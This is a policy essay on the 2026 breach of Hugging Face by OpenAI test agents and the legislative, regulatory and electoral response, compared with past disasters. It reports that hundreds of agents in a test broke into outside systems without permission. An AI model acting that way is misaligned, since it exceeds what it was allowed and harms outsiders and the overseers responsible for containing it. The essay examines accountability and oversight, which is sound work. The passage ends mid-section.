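
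On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on how the company secured and monitored its tests. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general called the breach "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all its data on the incident. Lawyers often make such demands before an investigation or lawsuit to stop a company from deleting its records.

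OpenAI published its own report in late August. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but their inquiry was incomplete and limited in scope, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

Josh Hawley, the Republican co-sponsor of the GUARD Act, opened a Senate inquiry on 10 September. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. He gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and asked for a wide range of internal documents. The documents could matter more than the answers, judging by Carl Levin's experience with Goldman Sachs.

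Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day, asking him to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied to the senators that the breach was an important moment for AI safety and that the company had investigated it extensively, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

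The effort most likely to produce a law was a negotiation between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, sets out the terms they were discussing:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
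- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- The law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators disagreed over who would test the models. Klobuchar said that developers must work with government experts to verify and test them.

The prospects for a bill rose and fell within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce one as early as the following week. A day later, she reported that disagreements had reemerged (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut". By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the talks had stalled.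 Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, adding, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Cruz had also cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Attention to one AI problem can therefore delay action on another, even when voters care about both.

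Other senators tried to bypass the committees. In mid-September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but the attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). At the end of the month a Republican objection stopped the Democrat Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on healthcare cybersecurity and the tax agency's customer service (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). One senator can block a request for unanimous consent, as Lisa Murkowski did over oil liability in 2010, so these failures are little evidence of how a majority would have voted.

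Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

### The voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a safety accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

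The voluntary superintelligence accord that major AI executives signed created no binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. CBS News (2026) quotes a more favorable description in its title, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice-President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

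Trump also signed an executive order that day. It replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A few days later he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined it.

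The accord had some practical effect. The Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which many of them might not have done on their own. But the accord also gave Republicans in Congress a reason to wait, since they could say the president was dealing with the problem. BP's $20 billion fund had similarly taken pressure off the Senate in 2010.

Two weeks earlier, campaigners had argued against relying on voluntary promises. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They called recent transparency pledges a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will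 allow them to".

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" the day after the signing. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Goldman's executives testified in 2010 and gave Levin his most memorable exchange. Altman avoided a similar scene by staying away, but left his critics to describe the breach without him.

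Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that about 700 had taken part in the breach. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." The Democrat Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many incidents, so outsiders did not know how common such behaviour was. Voters can see an oil spill when it washes up on a public beach, but they learned of the July breaches mainly because the companies disclosed them.

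Most of the discussion of remedies concerned liability. Hawley wanted the ordinary rule "if you break it, you pay for it" to apply to AI developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said victims could already sue for negligence or a defective product, and that federal and state laws against unfair business practices might also apply. He found criminal law harder to use because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act, and no person had intended this one. He urged Congress to consider holding developers strictly liable, even if they were careful, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

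The day before, a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California under the state's existing law on computer access. The group asked for a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and sought no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach had been serious.

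### Europe's investigations and the bills of late 2026

The European Commission could act without a new law. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption might cover the tests in which the breaches occurred, in which case the Act could apply to a finished model but not to those tests.

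In the United States three members of the House published an outline on 19 November, under the title Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It became a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised her FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would do it:

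| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Models must meet government standards | Developer needs a licence for each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
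| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would apply to models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the July breach happened during a test. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders such as Hugging Face. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require people to keep supervising AI research. In practice, CAISI could forbid a company from fully automating that research.

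Even the strictest of these bills, the SAFE AI Act, would mostly take effect 18 months after it passed. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most companies would have until mid-2028 to comply.

### The case against the bills

Opponents most often argued that restrictions would help China. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but warned, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared her worry and said policymakers faced two bad options.

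The Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which strictly controls the internet and social media, would let AI agents run loose. His doubt was reasonable for agents that the Chinese public could use, but Beijing might still develop powerful agents for its own purposes. The argument about China is strongest against a long pause like the one Sanders proposed. It is much weaker against a rule that companies must contain their tests or pay for the damage, because such a rule need not slow development much and a company that loses control of its agents does not strengthen the United States against China.

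The dispute over preemption began before the breaches. On 4 June Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte published the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that broke the safety rules could have owed up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them.

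Trahan's office argued in a document that the federal government could better enforce the transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules in the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies would then have one set of rules. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum that states had set into a maximum. ARI also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing the idea.

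None of the three bills of late 2026, including Trahan's own, overrides stronger state laws, which is the clearest sign that the politics of frontier AI had changed since June. Oil companies lost on the same point in 1990, when the Oil Pollution Act let states keep their own liability laws. But the Senate's Republican leaders still wanted to override state AI laws in September, and any bill would have needed their help to pass.

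Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious developer that wants strong regulation, drew criticism for a draft bill it was circulating among members of Congress in the autumn. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

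The requirement to go to court has a reasonable purpose, since it would stop officials from blocking a company's product for political reasons, but it would be hard to satisfy. A few months before the breach, nobody could have proved that OpenAI's models were about to attack Hugging Face. Hashim feared that passing such a law would relieve the pressure for a stronger one, as drug and cosmetics firms in the 1930s had hoped their narrow law would.

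### Election money on both sides

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through two rival networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

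The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

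Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an author of AI regulation, but the result hardly showed that voters opposed regulation, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The side with the larger budget also lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on all the primaries at $50.7 million, and more than two-fifths of it went on this one candidate.

The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes the retreat largely to public anger about data centres and jobs, and to the New York race. The breaches may have added to the industry's unpopularity, but he does not single them out as a cause of the retreat.

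Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost in November despite $4.8 million in spending by Leading the Future, the most it spent on any competitive race. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the elections a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

That overstates what the results show. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those funded by Public First, and Democrats won control of Congress. Many of these candidates would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats. People may also vote against a data centre because they are worried about electricity bills, water or noise, without having any view on how OpenAI should test its models.

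AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The split between them weakened the industry, because a politician who supported regulation could now hope that AI money would be spent for them, as well as fear that it would be spent against them. This split does not fit Olson's picture of a small group with a common interest. But members of the public supplied little of the money on either side. If Bores had won, he would have owed part of his victory to a network backed by one of the companies he wanted to regulate.

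### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans wanted rules on AI well before the breaches. In a Gallup poll of April and May 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Another 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned.

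These questions measure different things. Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed but did not mention China in that choice, and some might have answered differently if it had. Pew asked about daily life, which could bring to mind a chatbot, a job application or a fake photograph. Neither poll asked whether a frontier model should need a licence.

Polls published after the breaches suggest that the public remained worried. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. Hashim and colleagues reported that voters in a poll for the newsletter Transformer wanted the next president to support a slowdown. But the pollsters asked different questions from those Gallup and Pew asked, so the results cannot show how much the breaches changed public opinion.

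The breaches may not have needed to change many people's opinions. Culpepper and colleagues argue that politicians can ignore a popular preference until voters care enough to act on it. The Gallup result was already lopsided in 2025, when Congress did little. By the autumn of 2026, candidates were attacking one another over data centres and senators of both parties were competing to introduce AI bills. The main change was probably how much AI mattered to politicians, and the breaches contributed to it along with jobs, electricity and the deaths of teenagers.

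### What was binding by 6 December

By 6 December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in response to the breaches. The June order and the September accord were voluntary, and the deadline for hiring auditors depended on the accord. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases, so the government already had more influence over the companies than the statutes gave it. But Trump or a later president could give up that influence without a vote in Congress, as happened with some of the drilling rules issued after Deepwater Horizon.

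The binding rules predated the breaches. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois had also passed frontier safety laws before July. The European Commission's new powers followed a timetable the EU had set in 2024. Courts could apply ordinary laws on negligence and computer access, but no judge had yet ruled on the Hugging Face breach.

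The public had not yet overcome the AI industry on frontier models, but it had made the industry's position harder to defend. By December, a leading Democrat on the issue was no longer willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal ones, as she had been in June. OpenAI and its rivals had accepted audits, at least on paper, and the largest AI super PAC was avoiding close races.

The new bills also have little time, since they will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress and can reintroduce the bills, but Trump, who opposed wider rules on AI in September, could veto whatever they pass.

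## When disasters lead to reform and when they do not

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI five months after the July breaches, which is not unusual. Legislatures acted within three months of some earlier disasters and scandals, but after others they took years or never acted. The table compares these cases, with time counted from when the public learned of the disaster or misconduct. The American count for thalidomide therefore starts with the Washington Post's article in July 1962. "Harm" means harm inside the country or state whose legislature had to decide.

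| Case | Harm | Proposal already pending | Time to law | Firm to blame | Party division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | 105 deaths | 4 years | 8 months | Massengill | Slight | Proof of safety before sale |
| Thalidomide, US, 1962 | 17 affected births (official count) | 15 months | 3 months | Richardson-Merrell | None in final votes | Proof of efficacy, controls on trials |
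| Thalidomide, West Germany, 1961 | Over 2,500 affected babies | None | 15 years | Grünenthal | Unclear | Proof of safety and efficacy |
| Santa Barbara, US, 1969 | Oiled coast, no deaths | 2 years | 14 months | Union Oil | Slight | Limited liability for clean-up |
| Exxon Valdez, US, 1989 | Oiled coast, no deaths | About 14 years | 17 months | Exxon | Slight | Higher liability, double hulls |
| Deepwater Horizon, US, 2010 | 11 deaths, largest spill | 7 months, mostly on other matters | No major law | BP | Sharp | Rules made without Congress |
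| Fukushima, Germany, 2011 | None | Phase-out law from 2002 | Under 4 months | None in Germany | Slight | Closure of every reactor |
| Goldman Sachs, US, 2010 | Heavy losses in the financial crisis | Under a year | 3 months | Goldman Sachs | Sharp | Dodd-Frank Act |
| Cambridge Analytica, California, 2018 | Misused data | Under a year (ballot initiative) | 3 months | Facebook | None in final vote | Privacy law |
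| Cambridge Analytica, US Congress, 2018 | Misused data | Several rival bills | No law | Facebook | Some | $5 billion settlement |
| Haugen documents, US Congress, 2021 | Disputed harm to teenagers | No duty-of-care bill | No law after 5 years | Facebook | Slight in Senate | Lawsuits and settlements |
| Chatbot deaths, California, 2025 | A few known deaths | 7 months | 7 weeks after the Raine lawsuit | OpenAI, Character.AI | Slight | Narrow law on companion chatbots |
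| AI agent breaches, US, 2026 | Break-ins, no deaths | Early drafts | No law by 6 December | OpenAI | Cuts across parties | Voluntary accord |

The amount of harm does little to predict whether reform follows. Thalidomide injured about 150 times as many babies in West Germany as the official count for the United States, yet West Germany took about sixty times as long to pass a comparable law. Germany's most drastic measure followed an accident that hurt nobody there. Of the three oil spills, only the largest and deadliest led to no major law. Harm presumably has to reach some minimum before anyone reports it, but every event in the table was well above that level.

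Whether legislators already had a proposal comes closest to separating the quick laws from the rest. All eight laws that took less than eighteen months drew on an existing bill, a ballot initiative or an earlier law. In the other five cases, legislators had nothing comparable, a bill mostly about something else, or several competing drafts. But this column depends on judgement, because almost every contested subject has some bill in committee, and it is easy to call a bill ready once it has passed.

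Whether journalists could name a firm to blame explains almost nothing about which disasters led to reform, because they could do so in every case but one. The exception is Germany, which closed its reactors after the Fukushima disaster even though the plant's operator was Japanese.

In the summer of 2010, party division in the Senate stopped the oil spill bill but not Dodd-Frank. The Democrats were slightly short of 60 votes on both, but they gained a few Republicans on Dodd-Frank and lost two of their own oil-state senators on the spill bill. When the numbers are that close, the local interests of a few senators can matter more than any feature of the disaster.

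### Disasters that people forget

These cases are not a fair sample of disasters. Histories of a law usually mention the disaster that came before it, but disasters that led to no law are more easily forgotten.

Suppose a country has 100 corporate scandals, with a reform bill already pending for 50 of them. Eight of the scandals with a pending bill lead to a law, compared with two of those without one. A pending bill therefore raises the chance of a law from 4 to 16 per cent, but reform still fails about five times out of six. Someone who studied only the ten scandals that led to laws would find that eight had a bill pending, and might conclude that a pending bill nearly guarantees success.

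Many scandals have probably been forgotten. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee sorted Australian, British and American newspaper articles about banks from 2007 to 2018 and found that scandals were a regular and possibly growing part of the coverage. Major banking laws were much rarer than scandals.

Three recent American failures are a useful check on the table:

- **Equifax, 2017.** Hackers stole Social Security numbers and other details of about 147 million people from this credit bureau, which had not fixed a known software flaw. Members of Congress had been proposing national rules on data breaches since 2005, but disagreed over whether to preempt state laws. Congress made credit freezes free in 2018, in the same act that loosened Dodd-Frank, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in 2019, but Culpepper told Grossmann in April 2026 that the country still had no serious federal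 privacy law.
- **FTX, 2022.** This cryptocurrency exchange collapsed owing customers about $8 billion, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years for fraud. He had been the best-known supporter of a pending bill on crypto trading, which died after his company did. Congress passed its first major crypto law in July 2025, on digital tokens tied to the dollar, and the industry had lobbied for it.
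- **East Palestine, 2023.** A Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio, and about 2,000 people had to leave their homes. Within a month JD Vance, then a Republican senator, and the Democrat Sherrod Brown introduced a rail safety bill. It passed in committee but never reached the Senate floor, and later versions had not become law by the start of 2026.

All three scandals had a company to blame and weeks of national coverage. The rail bill had sponsors from both parties, and the proposals on data breaches were twelve years old. So the conditions that seem to explain the successes also occur in failures. FTX shows that a scandal can even discredit a pending bill if the culprit helped promote it.

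Americans also disagreed about what to blame for FTX's collapse. Prospect reports that 31 per cent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14 per cent of Republicans, many of whom saw FTX's founder as a dishonest Democratic donor. People who blame one dishonest man have little reason to want new rules for everyone else.

### Studies that start from the events

Researchers can avoid relying on remembered cases by listing events first and then checking what governments did after each one. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, did this for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement, governments had rated their own progress on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers defined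 a country's change in policy as:

*policy change = average rating in 2011–2015 − average rating in 2007–2011*

They then divided each country's deaths, economic losses, people affected and number of events in 2007–2011 by its own long-term averages, using a database of 10,976 events since 1970. A country with twice its usual losses would score 2.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but their progress was almost unrelated to how often or how badly hazards had struck them. If anything, countries with worse disasters improved slightly less. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times normal, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but its rating did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times normal, and it reported the second-largest improvement in the study.

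This is better evidence about hazards than about scandals, because an earthquake does not involve company executives whom legislators can question. The governments also rated themselves, and the ratings cover only disaster planning. Japan scores zero even though it replaced its nuclear regulator in those years.

The study's timing may matter more, because both the hazards and the starting ratings come from 2007–2011. A country that reformed soon after an earthquake in 2008 would start with a higher rating and appear to have changed less. Most of the laws in the table passed that quickly. The researchers checked that countries with high and low starting ratings responded alike, but that would not reveal a reform already included in the starting rating.

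Gun laws allow a closer test, because the fifty American states legislate on the same subject and mass shootings are close to random. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 169 mass shootings from 1989 to 2014. Each shooting killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the attacker. Gang violence and other crime were excluded.

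Researchers compared the change in each state after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. For instance, if the number of gun bills rose from 16 to 19 in a state with a shooting and from 16 to 17 elsewhere, the shooting would account for two of the three extra bills.

A mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills in the state the next year, or about 2.4 extra bills. Each additional death raised the number of bills by 2.3 per cent. Each hour of network evening news about guns after a shooting was associated with a 13 per cent increase, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of deaths and coverage are hard to separate.

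In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The researchers found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party controlled the legislature. Poliquin gives the later example of Texas, which in 2021 stopped requiring people to have a licence to carry a handgun.

Many Republican legislators believed that more armed citizens would stop attackers, and their supporters were better organised than their opponents. Gun control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. When a shooting drew attention to guns, the side with more members and more legislative seats used that attention to push for the laws it wanted. Similarly, after FTX collapsed, the crypto industry campaigned successfully for rules that suited it.

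The finding on stricter laws is less certain than the one on looser laws. The people hired to classify the laws disagreed about nearly half of them, and Luca and colleagues excluded those laws when they measured the direction of change. Shootings that killed ten or more people were followed by more tightening under both parties, but that result rests on only 11 observations. The data also end before 2018, when Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland. A year later, the legislature allowed teachers to carry guns.

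### What news of a scandal does to public opinion

Culpepper and Lee's experiments test an earlier step, whether people who read about a scandal want more regulation. Over almost a decade, their project surveyed nearly 70,000 people in several studies, including one on bank scandals in six countries.

For that study, Culpepper and colleagues surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States early in 2020, and invited them back for a second survey. Each person who returned read one randomly assigned article. Some read about a real bank scandal, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers, while a control group read about an ordinary company such as Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements, such as that executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to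 5.

A plain account of the scandal raised support for regulation by 0.10 points, and an account built around one victim raised it only slightly more, by 0.11. Versions that quoted politicians or described the bank's influence over its regulators raised it by 0.10 to 0.13. The differences between versions were small enough to be chance. In Britain alone and in Switzerland alone, the overall effect was also too small to rule out chance. A later round with different scandals again found a rise across the six countries combined.

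A tenth of a point is small, about 15 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. But each person read only one article, whereas a real scandal can last for weeks.

A modest average change in opinion can also create a majority. In 2023 Culpepper and colleagues tested the effect of an article about Cambridge Analytica in a study of 3,986 people in four countries. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, the share strongly supporting regulation of technology companies rose from 36 to 50 per cent. The effect was larger in the United States than in Britain, although the researchers had expected Americans not to respond, since the largest technology companies are American.

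American opinion on climate hardly moved. In the Exxon experiment only Democrats changed their views on regulation, and Culpepper told Grossmann that neither party's supporters came to think climate change more important. He and Lee explain this by distinguishing "hard" issues, which people know they need to think about, from "easy" ones, on which they already have a gut reaction. Most people have no settled opinion on how much capital a bank should hold, so news about banks can persuade them. By 2015 climate had become an easy issue for Americans. According to Prospect, a survey of 36,000 people in four countries found that Americans were exceptionally sure they understood climate change, though their views on it were not unusual.

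Distrust of government can also weaken the effect. In another experiment by Culpepper and his co-authors, with 7,426 people in the six countries, an article that described the economy as unfairly rigged raised support for redistribution everywhere except the United States. Culpepper explained to Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’* that American readers seemed to accept that the system was rigged but did not trust the state to redistribute money. News of corporate misconduct could likewise do little to raise support for regulation among people who think regulators are useless.

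The experiments also ensured that people saw the article. In a review of Culpepper and Lee's book, the media scholar Dave Karpf warns that billionaires can now buy the outlets that would bring a scandal to a wide audience. He mentions the Ellison family's purchase of CBS, which broadcasts the investigative programme *60 Minutes*. If he is right, future scandals may have less effect than the experiments suggest, even if the people who read about them react just as strongly.

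### Whether crises produce bad laws

The public can overcome an industry's opposition and still end up with a bad law. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how this might happen in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When some people express alarm, the danger comes to mind more easily for others. Some of them repeat the warning because so many people seem to believe it, and others because doubting it would make them look callous. Each repetition makes the danger seem more likely, and politicians eventually have to respond.

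Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. Residents' fears led to evacuations from 1978 and helped bring about a costly federal clean-up law in 1980, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak.

The study of gun laws offers some support for their theory. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that one death in a mass shooting prompted as many new bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Germany's closure of its reactors also fits the theory, if the estimates of deaths from the coal smoke that followed are right. Nohrstedt and colleagues also note that pressure to "do something" after a disaster can lead politicians to adopt hasty and disproportionate measures.

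Kuran and Sunstein wanted experts, partly shielded from public alarm, to compare risks and weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. This would help if panic were the main danger, but an organised industry has the most influence over slow, technical processes that few voters follow.

The legal scholar Roberta Romano made a more specific case against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, House Republicans supported only a mild reform. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs, and five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the much stricter Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

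In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano compared several of the law's requirements with the research available when Congress passed it. One requirement banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, though most studies had found no sign that such work made audits worse. In her view, Congress had adopted remedies that their supporters had promoted for years, without asking whether they would have prevented the frauds that prompted the law.

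A bill can wait for years without anyone testing whether it would work, so her criticism is a problem for anyone who concludes from Kingdon that reformers only need a proposal ready when the policy window opens.

The main reply, which Coffee made to Romano, is that many sound proposals would never pass without a crisis. Culpepper gave Gultasli an older example. He said that some 200 proposed laws on food hygiene failed in the United States between 1880 and 1900, while a few meatpacking companies dominated the industry. Reform came in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the slaughterhouses. The example is imperfect because Europeans were refusing to buy American meat over its poor hygiene, so the packers also stood to gain from federal inspection. Luca and colleagues similarly argue that a burst of legislative activity on guns after a shooting need not be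 an overreaction if legislators had been deadlocked beforehand.

American drug law suggests that a rule passed in haste is not necessarily worse than one prepared carefully. Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938, only after the elixir deaths, and Frances Kelsey later used that requirement to hold up thalidomide. The efficacy rule of 1962 was prepared far more thoroughly, with long hearings and detailed negotiations with the industry, yet it is the one Peltzman attacked.

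Congress can also correct a bad law later. In 2010 it permanently exempted small companies from one of the most expensive requirements of Sarbanes-Oxley, an outside audit of their financial controls. Olson's theory suggests that such corrections are easier to get than the original reform, because firms that bear the cost of a bad rule have a strong reason to organise against it. But this applies only when the rule burdens firms, not when it harms scattered people such as patients or those who breathe coal smoke.

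## What kind and size of AI incident would shift the political balance

The teenage deaths linked to chatbots led to binding state laws within months, while the agent breaches of July 2026 had produced none by December. But a law that let the government block frontier models would cost the largest AI companies far more than the chatbot laws did, so how serious an incident has to be depends on which law people want.

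### A product rule, a licence or a halt

A narrow product rule limits one use of AI. To support it, voters only have to believe that a product hurt someone and that its maker could have prevented the harm. A few deaths can be enough, as they were in California.

A licensing regime would make developers get the government's permission before releasing a frontier model, as drug companies have had to for new drugs since 1962. To support this, voters would have to believe that developers cannot be trusted to judge the safety of their own models, and that the danger comes from what those models can do. If a hospital's AI system mixed up two patients' records, people might want rules for hospitals but would have little reason to want a licence for every frontier model.

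A halt would stop companies from training more capable models, at least for a time. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligent systems and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. People who support a halt have to believe that nobody can make the next generation of models safe. That is much harder for an incident to establish, because an incident can only show what an existing model did.

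Germany did give up nuclear power after Fukushima, but it had an anti-nuclear party and other sources of electricity. A lasting halt to AI would also need other countries to join. Two environmental disasters of the 1980s led to international agreements, with very different results:

- **Chernobyl, 1986.** Fallout crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and members to negotiate a response. Governments adopted two conventions within five months. These required countries to warn each other of accidents and set up a way to request help, but they did not close any reactors.
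- **The ozone hole, 1985.** Scientists had warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals might destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted limits for years. After the discovery of the hole, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and they later strengthened the agreement into a phase-out. It helped that the chemical company DuPont expected to sell substitutes.

The ozone agreement is the closer precedent for a halt, and countries reached it without a single identifiable death. But AI developers have no substitute to sell that would earn them as much as better models, and no international body has comparable experience with AI.

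### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In 2026, AI safety researchers who favour a halt proposed eight conditions for an incident to work as a warning shot:

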